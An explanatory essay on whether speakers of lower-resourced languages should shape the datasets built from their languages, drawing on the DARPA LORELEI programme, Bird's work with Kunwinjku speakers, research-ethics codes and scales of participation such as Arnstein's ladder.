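# Involving speakers of lower-resourced languages in building datasets: what it means beyond annotation and whether it reduces harm

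## How language datasets are made and where speakers usually come in

A language dataset is a collection of text or recorded speech that developers use to build or test language technology, such as machine translation, speech recognition or chatbots. Some datasets contain only raw text. Others also include annotations, which are labels, translations or transcriptions added according to instructions. English datasets are enormous, and many of the people who build them speak English. Most other languages have smaller datasets, and few of the people who build them speak the language. A team at a university or company, often in another country, designs the dataset, and speakers of the language work on it only as annotators, if at all.

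Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, objected to this arrangement. They questioned whether it is ethical to research the languages of marginalised people who have no say in the work, and they argued that including speakers as participants can help lower the risk of harm. How well either claim holds up depends on how speakers are included. A project can hire fluent speakers, pay them fairly or give them power over decisions, and it can easily do one of these without the others.

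### What the data are for

Developers use datasets to train systems and to test them. They train a translation system on pairs of sentences, such as a Somali sentence and a human translation of it in English. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over many pairs to make the human translations more probable outputs. To test the system, developers hold some pairs back from training, have the finished model translate the Somali sentences, and score how close its English is to the human translations. A fixed test set that many teams use to compare their systems is called a benchmark. Other tasks need different labels. For example, a system that finds names in text learns from sentences in which somebody has marked the people, places and organisations.

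Developers first train large language models, the kind behind chatbots, on large amounts of raw text, most of it English. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024), a brief for the US-based Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that many leading models are trained on nearly a thousand times more English text than text in other languages.

A mistake in training data is one example among many and may have little effect on the resulting system. The same mistake in a test set directly affects the score that other researchers read. Lignos and colleagues point out that when a program produced the "correct" answers in the test set, a high score only measures how closely one system can imitate another. A developer who cannot read the language has little besides the score by which to judge the system.

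### What makes a language lower-resourced

Lignos and colleagues define a lower-resourced language as one that has received fewer resources than the most studied languages, whether those resources are datasets, models, papers or money. They prefer "lower" to the more common "low" because languages fall along a continuum, and a language's place on it also depends on the task. Their example is Inuktitut, which some 35,000 to 40,000 people speak in the Canadian Arctic. A large body of government text exists in both Inuktitut and English, and in 2020 it supported a shared task, a competition in which many teams build systems for the same problem. As a result, Inuktitut has plenty of translation models. But when Lignos and colleagues wrote, it had few labelled datasets for other tasks, such as finding names in news text, and they knew of no large multilingual language model that included it.

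The number of speakers is also a poor guide to how much data a language has. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the African research network Masakhane, compared the sizes of Wikipedias in May 2020. English had about six million articles. Yoruba, with almost 40 million speakers, had 32,572, and Igbo, with 27 million, had 1,487. Luo had 4.2 million speakers and no articles. Afrikaans had about 50% more articles than Swahili but less than a fifth as many speakers. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the shortage to social causes as much as technical ones. Colonial governments imprisoned authors for writing in their own languages, suitable keyboards were lacking, and few people could attend university. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main conferences in natural language processing, the field that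 builds these systems, were African.

Language technology still covers few African languages. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) gathers figures for the continent's 2,144 living languages. At least 150 of them, about 7%, have some form of speech recognition, though it may work badly. Fewer than 80 appear in any benchmark for natural language processing, and 20, just under 1%, are served by a regional large language model. These counts come from different sources, and the groups are not nested. They do imply that at least 70 languages have speech recognition but appear in none of the benchmarks Marivate counted.

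Coverage is similarly low in other regions, though Marivate's figures for these regions cover only particular collections rather than all existing data. In Southeast Asia, the SEACrowd collection covers 36 of an estimated 1,300 indigenous languages. IndicGenBench, a South Asian benchmark, covers 29 of roughly 800, and benchmarks for the indigenous languages of the Americas together cover fewer than 25 of more than 1,000.

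### Who does the work

Nekoto and colleagues divide the work of making a translation system into six roles, most of which also apply to other kinds of dataset. *Content creators* write or say something in the language. To do this digitally, they need a device and a keyboard that supports the language. *Translators*, who may be professionals, researchers or online pieceworkers, put that content into a second language. *Curators* select which texts go into the dataset, and should understand the languages well enough to catch bad translations and garbled characters. *Language technologists* train models on the dataset. They need software and computing power, but don't need to speak the language. *Evaluators* judge the model's output, so they need to know both languages. *Stakeholders* are the people affected by the process. They usually speak one of the languages, and their demand starts the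 process.

For a pair like English and French, people with the right skills and tools fill every role, and content makes better systems possible, which lead to more translation and more content. For a lower-resourced language, several roles tend to go to people who do not know it. Curators from outside the society often cannot find good sources or translators, and cannot check whether their data is valid. Evaluators who cannot read the output rely on automatic scores instead. Even in the careful work of Guzmán and colleagues, who built translation test sets for Nepali, Sinhala, Khmer and Pashto in 2019, every role was filled, but according to Nekoto and colleagues, none of the curators or evaluators understood the languages.

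Filling the roles with speakers would fix that fault, but it would not by itself give the speakers any power. The same speaker can translate, curate and evaluate, all to a high standard, on a project whose aims and terms someone else has set.

### What gets decided, and when

Someone has to make at least seven decisions when creating a dataset. The table shows the usual order, though individual projects vary.

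| Decision | What it settles | When it usually falls |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which task the data serve, and for whom | Before annotators arrive |
| Sources | Where the material comes from; whether to translate existing data or create new | Mostly before; annotators may help to search |
| Dialect and script | Which variety counts as "the language" | Before, often by default, through the choice of sources |
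| Label scheme | Which categories exist and how to treat hard cases | Before; a pilot may change it |
| Pay | The rate, or that the work is voluntary | Before, as part of the offer |
| Licence | Who may use the data, and on what terms | Rights in the sources before; terms for users before or after |
| Release | Whether, when and at what price the data come out | After the annotators have finished |

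The choice between translating existing material and creating new material affects what a dataset covers. Translation from English is convenient, but it carries over English-speaking people, places and topics. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen describe how the research community IndoNLP avoided part of this problem by hiring bilingual speakers to translate an Indonesian dataset, instead of an English one, into ten local languages. AI4Bharat, a university laboratory in India, created new material by recording speakers of 22 languages, partly by having pairs of them act out everyday scenes. After a pilot in a rural district, the team replaced a scene about hailing a cab with one about arranging transport for cattle or grain. A speaker who joined after the script was final could have performed the cab scene fluently, but the recording would have been about something people there seldom do.

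Much the same is true of dialect. A dataset built from newspapers will contain the language of newspapers, even if nobody chose that. Covering other varieties takes a deliberate decision, as with JEEM, a dataset of image descriptions and questions in the Arabic of Jordan, Egypt, the Emirates and Morocco. *Low-Resource, High-Impact* (Artemova, Burchell and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on building datasets for lower-resourced languages, uses JEEM as a case study. Its outline of an annotation project also follows the order in the table, with the task designed and the guidelines written before annotators are recruited, trained and checked.

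Writing the instructions before annotation begins is sensible, since nobody can label anything without them. But it means that annotators join when the fewest decisions are still open. An annotator who finds that the categories do not fit the language can pick the nearest one or complain. Whether the complaint changes anything depends on whether the designers left time and money for a revision.

### Collecting text without any speakers

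The cheapest way to build a text dataset uses no annotators. One program downloads web pages, another predicts each page's language, and filters remove text that looks low-quality. Several large multilingual text collections were built in roughly this way. Speakers wrote the pages, but nobody asked them about the dataset or showed it to them.

Programs can also produce labels. WikiAnn, which Pan and colleagues released in 2017, marks names in Wikipedia text in 282 languages. Its makers transferred labels from English, using the links between Wikipedia articles on the same subject in different languages, and then refined them by training a system partly on its own output. Speakers of almost all of the languages had no input. The makers called the dataset a "silver standard", acknowledging that it fell short of human work. It became part of XTREME, a widely used multilingual benchmark, and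 Lignos and colleagues found that papers sometimes use WikiAnn without mentioning that software produced the labels.

A sampling rule can remove languages from a dataset, perhaps without anyone intending it. In 2019, Rahimi and colleagues divided WikiAnn into fixed portions for training and testing, and most people now download that version. Their procedure grouped sentences by the type of name in them, took equal numbers from each group and skipped any language in which the rarest type fell below a minimum. This removed Hausa and Wolof because each had too few sentences with one type of name, although both had usable sentences in the original dataset.

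Religious text is another common source, because missionaries have translated it into so many languages. JW300 drew on the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses and covered more than 300 languages, with an average of around 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair. The site that distributed it had described it as free for non-commercial use, and its makers had taken the licence to be settled. Lignos and colleagues report that a copyright complaint then led to its removal, pending formal permission.

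Scraping has provided data for many languages that would otherwise have had none, and even Lignos and colleagues grant that WikiAnn is probably better than nothing where no human annotation exists. But errors that any speaker would notice, including text in the wrong language, can remain in a published dataset for years. In a newer compromise, a language model drafts the data and speakers correct it. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen prefer this to full automation when money is short. It involves speakers again, but as correctors of a draft they did not ask for.

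### Hiring speakers as annotators: the LORELEI programme

In the other common arrangement, the project hires speakers or recruits them as volunteers to translate, transcribe or label data. Speakers have an annotator-only role if they do only this work and decide nothing about the data's purpose, design, release or use. Lignos and colleagues call this role the status quo for annotation projects, and their main example is LORELEI, a large American programme.

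LORELEI stands for Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, started the programme in autumn 2015. It was designed for disasters in regions whose language no translation software handles adequately, when people outside need to know quickly what is happening and who needs help. *Corpus Building for Low Resource Languages in the DARPA LORELEI Program* (Tracey, Strassel and colleagues, 2019) describes how the evaluations imitated these conditions. The organisers kept the language secret until the test began. Teams then had 24 hours to return their first results, with no labelled training data in that language.

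The data came from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), an organisation at the University of Pennsylvania that produces and distributes language datasets. *Basic Language Resources for 31 Languages (Plus English)* (Tracey and Strassel, 2020) documents the 31 "language packs" the LDC made. Twenty-four covered a wide range of language families so that researchers could study how to transfer methods from one language to another. The other seven were used for the surprise tests.

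For each language in the larger group, LDC aimed to collect at least two million words of text. It collected more than 1.25 billion words of Russian and 600,000 of Wolof, the only language to miss the target. Each full pack was also meant to include a million words of parallel text (text with its translation). Of these, 900,000 were to be translated into English, and the other 100,000 were a fixed set of English words to be translated into every language. Annotators marked simple names in 75,000 words and did more detailed work on another 25,000. For "situation frames", they read a document and recorded what people needed, where, how badly, and whether something like civil unrest might hinder aid. Each pack also included a dictionary of at least 10,000 entries, a short grammar and some basic software.

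The programme made most design decisions centrally. Strassel and Tracey (2016) set out a single system of specifications, label sets and guidelines for the whole programme, with room to adapt to particular languages. This was reasonable, because results are hard to compare across languages if each has its own categories. According to Tracey and colleagues, situation frames concentrate on what "monolingual English-speaking mission planners" might need to direct a response. Speakers of the language could benefit if the planners sent the right help, but the label scheme was not built around questions speakers had asked. When its priorities shifted after the first ten languages, the programme ended one kind of grammatical labelling and moved the effort to names and situation frames.

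The speakers did much more than label data. They searched the web for sources in their languages and chose suitable documents. For the surprise languages, LDC relied heavily on their ingenuity to find any sources at all. They also wrote missing dictionary entries, corrected the automatic grouping of related documents and, on one crowdsourcing platform, vetted other workers. Of the nearly 42 million words of parallel text, 68% was already on the web, 27% came from commercial translation vendors and only 5% came from crowdsourcing, which worked for languages with many online workers, such as Spanish and Hindi. For the lowest-resourced languages, LDC relied mostly on vendors.

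Lignos and colleagues write that speakers had no significant involvement beyond their role as annotators. That slightly understates the range of tasks speakers did for LORELEI, because they also chose documents, which takes judgement and shapes what ends up in the data. But LDC's own account gives no reason to disagree on the point that matters more to the paper's argument. The work drew on speakers' fluency at almost every step, while DARPA and LDC set the purpose and the label scheme.

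Speakers did not control the release of the packs either. DARPA-funded groups, most of them in the United States, had the packs years before the public did. Tracey and Strassel announced that the packs would be published at low cost, with one or two planned for each month of 2020. That June, LDC (2020) also offered packs for over two dozen languages free, but only for COVID-19 research. By November 2021 the general public could get seven: Akan, Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Each cost 200 US dollars for non-members of the consortium. Lignos and colleagues concede that this was cheap by LDC's standards, but add that it can still be prohibitive in countries where wages are much lower. LDC's catalogue shows that two of the seven, Amharic and Somali, contained text and translations at that time but not the annotations.

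The situation has slowly improved since then. In late May 2026, the same catalogue listed packs for 26 languages, with Amharic still in the text-only version. *LORELEI Arabic Representative Language Pack* (Tracey, Strassel and colleagues, 2026) added a 27th in August. The languages without a pack in May included Mandarin, Spanish and Turkish, so some of the missing packs are for languages with plenty of other data.

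The Somali language pack took longer to release than most. Tracey, Strassel and colleagues published the full version, *LORELEI Somali Representative Language Pack* (2026), on 15 April 2026. It contains 13 million words of text, with name labels on about 73,000 of them. LDC's *LORELEI Multiway Translated Text* (2026) dates the creation of these packs to 2016–2019. Someone who labelled Somali names for the project but belonged to none of the funded groups therefore waited at least six years before the finished pack became generally available under LDC's user agreement for non-members.

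## The argument that speakers should have a say

A person who labelled Somali names for LORELEI had no say in what the labels were for or when the result came out. Lignos and colleagues ask whether it is ethical for marginalised people to have no say in research that involves them, but they do so in one sentence near the end of a paper that is mostly about bad data, and leave the reader to fill in the argument behind it. It seems to go like this:

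1. A language is often lower-resourced partly because of the marginalisation of its speakers.
2. Research on a language affects its speakers as a group, including those who take no part in it.
3. Marginalised people whom research affects in this way should have a say in it.
4. The annotator-only role gives speakers no say.

If all four are true, it is wrong to build datasets for these languages with speakers in annotator-only roles.

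Premise 2 is partly an interpretation. Research that "involves" marginalised people could mean research that employs them, but then the argument would cover only the working conditions of a few dozen annotators and leave out most Somali speakers. The broader reading fits the paper better, since Lignos and colleagues want speakers to be stakeholders as well as workers, but it is harder to defend.

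### A say for its own sake and a say to prevent harm

Lignos and colleagues also claim that giving speakers a say in datasets lowers the risk of harm. This is an instrumental reason to involve speakers, separate from the intrinsic argument that researchers owe them a say whatever the outcome.

The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, which the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) issued in 2016, recommend involving communities both because it shows respect for them and because it makes a study more relevant and more likely to succeed.

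Evidence about harm can undermine only the instrumental version of the argument. If researchers compared hundreds of datasets and found that the ones speakers had helped to design did just as much harm as the rest, the instrumental version would fail. People could still hold the intrinsic version, just as they can believe in electing their town council without believing that elected councils run the buses better. If giving speakers a say made things much worse, that might outweigh researchers' obligation to give them one, but the obligation would still exist.

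The instrumental version of the argument also justifies involving speakers only as far as doing so improves the results. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to get better products for less money. They brought office workers into the design of office technology, but the workers did not need to gain anything from it. In Scandinavia, at about the same time, the aim was democracy at work, giving employees more control over their wages and tasks. A company that involves people only to get better products for less money can stop asking them as soon as it finds a cheaper way to get the same information.

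An imaginary case helps to separate the two versions. A company builds a speech dataset for a language with 300,000 speakers. It hires forty of them at twice what a local teacher earns, explains the contract in their language and lets anyone leave with full pay. The transcripts cover every main dialect and contain almost no mistakes. The speech recogniser trained on them works well, and nobody is harmed. But the company made every decision, including the task, the dialects, the licence and the release date, without asking any speakers.

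The instrumental version of the argument gives little reason to think anything is wrong with this. Its defender could object that the company took a risk by leaving speakers out, but suppose the company's checks were good enough that there was no extra risk. Anything still wrong with the dataset must then be wrong for intrinsic reasons, and those depend on the premises.

### Are the speakers marginalised?

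The support for premise 1 is mostly historical. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the shortage of data for many languages to colonial rule and its aftermath. In many former colonies, people still need a European language to deal with the courts or get a formal job, although much of the population may not speak it. Local languages with many speakers are used less in official life, so less text in them ends up online. The colonial border between Nigeria and Niger left Hausa speakers with English as the official language on one side and French on the other.

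Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, make a similar argument about the present. Institutions decide which languages to digitise, and those decisions reflect which languages they value. On this view, a shortage of data is one result of a language's low status, and treating the shortage as a purely technical problem overlooks its cause.

These are interpretations of history rather than measurements, but the premise only has to be true in many cases. Lignos and colleagues themselves list marginalisation as one factor among several. Icelandic is one clear exception. A wealthy state uses it in schools and in parliament, so if it lacks a dataset for some task, the reason is probably that it has few speakers.

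The exceptions matter because the argument depends partly on marginalisation. Speakers of a powerful language who dislike a product can usually complain to a regulator, buy another one or build their own. Speakers of a marginalised language may have none of these options, so having a say in the project could be their only way to influence it.

### Effects on people who never worked on the dataset

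American rules on research with human subjects go back to *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission published in 1979. The report is largely about individuals. Its principle of respect for persons requires researchers to give weight to each person's considered choices, mainly by asking for informed consent.

The San peoples of southern Africa found this inadequate. The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) requires respect for the community as well as for individuals, and one of its complaints helps explain why. Researchers had asked young San trainees leading questions and published a biased paper based on their answers. According to the code, this did much damage among the public, so the consequences reached well beyond the trainees who had been questioned.

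Language data can have the same kind of effect. A system trained on text from one region's newspapers may work badly for people who speak the language elsewhere. The effects can also be less direct. *Must NLP be Extractive?* (Bird, 2024) describes a community in northern Australia that speaks Kunwinjku, a language with about 2,000 speakers. The recent introduction of a standard spelling had damaged people's confidence. They knew there was now a correct way to write their language but had not learned it, so writing anything down risked embarrassment. Text datasets could have a similar effect, because they usually favour one spelling and a system trained on them will repeat it.

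Datasets vary widely in how much they affect a language community. Three hundred test sentences that a few laboratories download will affect almost nobody, while a translation system that an immigration office relies on could affect thousands of people. Premise 2 is convincing for the immigration system and weak for the test sentences, so the argument supports giving speakers a larger say in projects that affect more people.

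### Why being affected might earn someone a say

Premise 3 rests on what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Warren (2017) writes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that it expresses a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, which is letting people shape their lives together and protect themselves from risks instead of being subject to forces they can hardly control. The principle also applies across borders. Fung and Gray, introducing a collection of essays on it, discuss people whose interests are at stake in a democracy's decisions but who have no democratic way to influence them. Most Somali speakers were in roughly that position with DARPA.

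Taken literally, the principle includes far too many people. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), pointed out that it is also circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what the decision is, and that depends on who makes it and which options they consider. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. For a Wolof dataset, that would include French aid workers and the developers of rival systems. The principle also has everyday counterexamples, such as a new bakery that may ruin the one across the road. Few people think the older bakery should have had a say in whether the new one opened.

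Being affected is therefore not enough to give someone a say. Supporting premise 3 requires a reason why speakers have a stronger claim over work on their language than a baker has over competing bakeries.

For Indigenous peoples, the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) provides one. Article 13 recognises their right to use, develop and pass on their languages. Article 31 recognises their right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and traditional knowledge. Article 18 recognises their right to take part, through representatives they choose, in decisions that would affect their rights. Together these articles come close to premise 3, and they avoid the problem of the baker, who has an interest in keeping customers but no right to them.

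The Declaration is not a treaty, however, and its duties fall mainly on states, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. Recordings of traditional stories clearly fall under Article 31, but it is hard to see how marking the names in a thousand news sentences interferes with anyone's right to use or control their language. It is also doubtful that the Declaration covers all speakers of a large language such as Yoruba, so the case for giving them a say would need a different argument.

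Research ethics provides an argument for giving speakers a say that does not depend on their being Indigenous. Under the CIOMS guidelines, researchers should involve communities from the design of a study to the publication of its results, and this is especially important for minorities and marginalised groups. But the guidelines leave researchers with considerable control. A community cannot insist on changes that would threaten a study's scientific validity, and the two sides should settle in advance who will have the final say. If they cannot agree, the researchers may have to give up the study.

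The San code is more demanding. San people and researchers are supposed to design the research idea together, and then the project needs approval through a process the San Council manages. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who worked on the code until he died in 2016, asked researchers to come in through the door, not the window.

Both documents are about research on people, which differs slightly from building a language dataset. When a community is badly split over a medical study, CIOMS advises ethics committees to urge the researchers to do it in another community. A team building a Wolof dataset can't switch to speakers of another language, so disagreement among speakers is harder to avoid, and it matters more who represents them.

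Premise 4 needs less defence because it follows from the definition of the annotator-only role. Annotators have some power because they can refuse the work, but refusing rarely changes the project, which can hire somebody else. People whose web pages end up in a dataset cannot even refuse if nobody tells them. Birhane and colleagues write that people have to know they are participating in order to participate.

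### Bird's doubts about the datasets themselves

Lignos and colleagues assume that the datasets should exist and want speakers to help make them. Steven Bird, a computational linguist who spent thirty years working on what technology could do for endangered languages, came to doubt that assumption. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), he criticises his field's account of its own work, in which linguists record a language, developers train systems on the recordings, and the systems help to keep the language alive. Bird finds scant evidence, after 25 years, that documentation has played a significant part in saving languages. Many other things affect whether a language survives, including whether parents pass it on to their children. The account also leaves out the speakers, who may have their own reasons for using one language or another.

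Bird gives the example of a speech scientist who asked a linguist for data. The scientist wanted only recordings of sentences with their translations, because the experiment was meant to start with no knowledge of the language. The linguist also had transcriptions and a dictionary, but the scientist did not need them or need to talk to any speakers. Bird objects that this kind of work pushes aside the people who know most about the language. He also thinks the premise of starting with no knowledge is false, because every language already has at least a word list and some known relatives.

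The criticism has since become common. Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), for example, warn in *Plurification in/of language technology* that language technology can become extractive when it treats communities only as sources of data. Bird is unusual in being willing to forgo the dataset altogether. If he is right, a say in the labels and the licence comes too late, because the most important decision was whether to make a dataset at all. When he asked two friends in northern Australia about their hopes for their language, they talked about knowledge and children rather than datasets.

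Speakers who really have a say in a project might turn it down. This is a problem for the argument of Lignos and colleagues, although they cite Bird with approval, because a research group with a deadline and a grant to build a dataset is badly placed to accept a refusal. Bird suggests starting with a small pilot, mainly to get to know people, and giving them a larger role in each later project.

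Bird's 2024 essay describes a dataset that came out of this approach. In Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people, residents were used to showing visitors around. Bird recorded eight of them giving the tour in Kunwinjku, with the same 18 stops each time. A senior elder approved the route. The guides taught what they wanted newcomers to know and received the standard rate for cultural work. The recordings were for use only in the community. The project involved fluent speakers, paid them fairly and gave them some power over decisions.

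The dataset is also tiny, with an hour and 41 minutes of speech, much of which makes sense only to someone standing in the right place. Bird accepts that it cannot scale or be reused elsewhere, and regards that as part of the design. Everyone apparently enjoyed taking part, though the only account comes from Bird, whom a local family had adopted. The work is good evidence that such a project is possible, but it is much less clear what someone who needs a working translation system should learn from it.

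### Consent, pay and exploitation

A critic might reply that speakers need no further say if annotators agree to the work and are paid fairly. Suppose a Somali teacher reads the contract, understands what the data are for, likes the pay and spends a month marking names. She is an adult who has made a considered choice. A committee that blocked the project in the name of the Somali language would show her less respect than the people who hired her did.

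This is a serious objection, but even the Belmont Report did not treat consent as sufficient. Its third principle is justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. Under this principle, researchers should not choose subjects merely because they are easy to find or manipulate, and treatments developed with public money should not benefit only people who can afford them. Nobody's health was at stake in LORELEI, but public money also paid for its language packs, and 200 dollars was a lot for many of the people whose languages were in them.

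Annotators may not get even these protections, because projects often treat them as workers rather than research subjects. Birhane and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images that more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped check. They write that such workers often lack the standard protections for research participants.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can exploit someone who agrees to it and gains from it, which is another reason consent may not be enough. If a tug captain demands a fortune to save a sinking ship, the owner is better off paying than losing the ship, but the captain has still taken unfair advantage. Similarly, a speaker with few other job offers might gain from accepting very low pay for annotation and still be exploited. This raises a puzzle, because a project that hires nobody exploits no one but also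 does nothing for speakers, and it would be odd if staying away were the fairest way to treat them.

The company paid its annotators well, so exploitation cannot explain what is wrong with the imaginary dataset. The better reply is that the teacher consented to her own part in the work but could not consent for the other speakers. Fair pay and informed consent may settle what the company owes its forty annotators, but not whether it owes anything to the other 299,960 speakers.

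The reply does not give a community power over the teacher either, because the community's say would add to her consent without replacing it. Under the CIOMS guidelines, researchers must always ask for individual consent as well, and take care that involving the community does not pressure anyone to join.

### Nobody owns a language

One view is that no one can own a language. Anyone may learn Somali, write a Somali dictionary or publish a study of Somali verbs, and it would be strange to make them ask permission. On this view, talk of a community's rights over its language could be used to stop people, including its own speakers, from writing about it.

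Some supporters of participation base their case on ownership. In 2020, Bird referred to the communities who own Indigenous languages and wrote about taking local people's sovereignty over their data seriously. Smart and colleagues note that some communities have their own understanding of language ownership, and that some Indigenous communities see their language as belonging to the land. Outsiders who work in a place usually have reason to respect such beliefs, even if they don't share them and a court wouldn't uphold them.

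The argument does not require speakers to own their language, though. Residents can have a say in a road through their neighbourhood without owning the street, because they will live with the noise, and premise 2 is the same type of claim. The objection also treats a language and what people say in it as the same thing. Nobody owns the Kunwinjku word for water, but a story, or knowledge of how to use a plant, may belong to someone. The San code criticises the theft of traditional knowledge and companies that profit from it without sharing the benefits. A licence can protect such material without claiming ownership of the language.

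So the objection rules out a general right to approve all work on a language, but it is a much weaker reason to deny people a say in a specific project that will affect them or use their knowledge.

### Delay and the burden of taking part

If a project spends two years on consultation, speakers go without its tool for those two years, and some of them may need it badly. It would be wrong for respect for speakers to leave them with nothing, especially in an emergency. LORELEI was designed for disasters, when people could die because of a delay of a few days.

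Bird would ask whether people need the tool in that language. His 2024 essay divides the world's roughly 7,000 languages into about 500 institutional ones, with standard spelling and formal education, and 6,500 that are mainly oral. Speakers of the oral languages usually use another language with outsiders, such as a regional variety of English, and Bird argues that speech recognition and translation should target that other language. If he is right, speakers of most of the 6,500 lose little by waiting for tools in their own language, and they might gain more from a system that understands the one they use with outsiders.

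That does not help with a language like Hausa, whose tens of millions of speakers have plenty of everyday uses for a good speech recogniser and lose out when it is delayed. But leaving speakers out does not guarantee speed. LORELEI made most of its design decisions centrally, and the public still waited years for the Somali pack. Asking speakers does not always slow things down much, either. They may well say that they want the tool as soon as possible, and it is then their decision to accept a rougher process.

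A related worry is that many people do not want the burden of participating. A farmer who speaks a lower-resourced language has a farm to run and may find a workshop on label schemes tedious, and unpaid meetings would add to the burden. Before the tours, Bird had trouble getting people in Kabulwarnamyo to turn up for his activities, and he came to see staying away as one way they shaped his work.

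But people can have a say without using it, just as citizens can vote without standing for office, or not vote at all. On the intrinsic version of the argument, it may be enough to make a genuine offer, at a reasonable time and with pay for any work, and to accept that most people will decline. The instrumental version requires more, because speakers can catch mistakes only if they take part. A project that aims to prevent harm has to make participation attractive enough that people with relevant knowledge join.

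### Languages with a state behind them

Much of the ethical case comes from small Indigenous communities, and it may not transfer to large languages. Kunwinjku has about 2,000 speakers, whereas Bengali has well over 200 million, including many computer scientists, and a national government. No group of elders could give approval on behalf of all Bengali speakers.

Lignos and colleagues put all of these languages on one scale, from fewer resources to more. In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, Bird (2022) rejects this scale and separates standardised languages, local languages and the contact languages that people use with outsiders. This distinction seems more useful for the ethical question because it draws attention to how people use a language and what institutions they have. A small dataset may be a minor inconvenience for speakers of one language and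 a sign of long exclusion for speakers of another.

A state can give speakers some of the influence that the argument calls for, because they can vote and their own universities can build the datasets. But a government may represent some speakers much better than others, and speakers of a low-status dialect may have as little influence over it as over a foreign company. Smith and colleagues discuss "sovereign AI", in which states develop their own systems to depend less on foreign companies. Their example is India, where the BharatGen project supports several Indian languages. They warn that such projects can challenge the dominance of English and still reproduce a ranking among the country's own languages and dialects, because officials now decide which ones to support.

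Having a state behind a language affects how its speakers should have a say more than whether they deserve one. For a large language, this might mean public consultation and open criticism from local researchers, with special attention to groups the government tends to ignore. For a language with 2,000 speakers, it can mean meeting many of them in person.

### What is wrong with the well-paid, accurate dataset?

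The company in the earlier example paid well, made almost no mistakes and asked nobody. If the language were Icelandic, it would be hard to find much wrong with this, because Icelanders could pass a law, complain loudly or fund their own dataset. This suggests that leaving speakers out of the decisions is not wrong in itself, and that marginalisation has to be part of the explanation when it is wrong.

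Suppose the language is marginalised, and a year later the company sells its recogniser to a police force that uses it to listen to the speakers' phone calls. That would plainly be wrong, but the instrumental version already covers harm from misuse. In the original story the company makes no such sale, yet the speakers are no better protected, because nothing prevents the sale except that the company does not want to make it.

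The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination. A tenant whose landlord could evict them at any moment is in a bad position even if the landlord is kind and never evicts them. The speakers in the imaginary case are in a similar position, at least where the recogniser is concerned. This seems the most plausible account of what the company did wrong, and it holds even if nobody owns the language and no annotator was underpaid.

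It also suggests that the wrong may be fairly small and possible to fix. A binding promise that speakers' representatives could veto new uses would remove a good part of the problem, and the company would not have to let 300,000 people vote on its label scheme. Someone who thinks the tenant has nothing to complain about until the landlord evicts them will probably see nothing wrong with the dataset, and no study of harm could settle that disagreement.

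## Degrees of involvement, from being consulted to governing the data

Real projects fall at many points between consulting nobody, as the imaginary company did, and giving speakers full control, but people describe them all in much the same words. Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) point out in *Vavanagi* that "community-based" can describe a project that occasionally consults speakers or one that speakers govern.

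### Three scales of participation

The best-known scale of participation comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which looked at how federal programmes against poverty and urban decay in 1960s American cities involved the residents they were supposed to help. Arnstein ranked the arrangements on eight rungs by how much power residents had over the result. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents over or correct their behaviour. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents can listen, speak and, at placation, advise, but officials still decide. Arnstein called these three tokenism. Residents have real power only on the top three. In a partnership they can negotiate, with delegated power they hold most of the decision-making seats, and under citizen control they run the programme.

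In one of her examples, officials in New Haven wrote a funding proposal before inviting residents to a meeting to discuss it. About 300 people came, most of them hostile. The director told them the meeting was an example of participation in planning, and asked for a show of hands on each part of the proposal, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. A language project could easily do the same by asking speakers whether they would like a speech recogniser.

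Even sincere consultation can mislead when people don't know what is possible. Poor mothers repeatedly told survey interviewers that they wanted playgrounds for small children. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, speakers may ask for a translation app because it is the only language technology they have seen.

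Arnstein warned that real programmes might need 150 rungs instead of eight, and that officials could hire poor people at any rung, either for their knowledge or to keep them quiet. So employing speakers, even at good wages, does not show which rung a dataset project is on.

Nekoto and colleagues use a different scale, from research on environmental health. Its lowest level is crowdsourcing, in which participants only collect data. Its highest is "extreme citizen science", in which people with no formal research training also help to define the problem, analyse the data and interpret the results. This scale measures how many stages of research people take part in, whereas Arnstein's ladder measures how much power they have. A speaker who takes part in every stage but has no influence over decisions would therefore rank high on this scale and low on Arnstein's.

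Olewale and colleagues made a scale specifically for language projects. It has four dimensions: who starts the project, who shapes its goals and methods, who leads the daily work, and who owns and controls the data. For each, the answer can be outsiders, the community or both, and they combine the answers into five levels.

| Level | What speakers do | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consulted | Give their views, for example before the launch | Run the project from day to day |
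| 2. Engaged | Contribute data or feedback | Plan and control the work |
| 3. Leading operations | Lead the daily work | Supply the core design |
| 4. Co-shaping the design | Substantially change the goals, methods and outputs | Start the project |
| 5. Governing | Start, design, run and govern the project | Nothing that speakers have not asked for |

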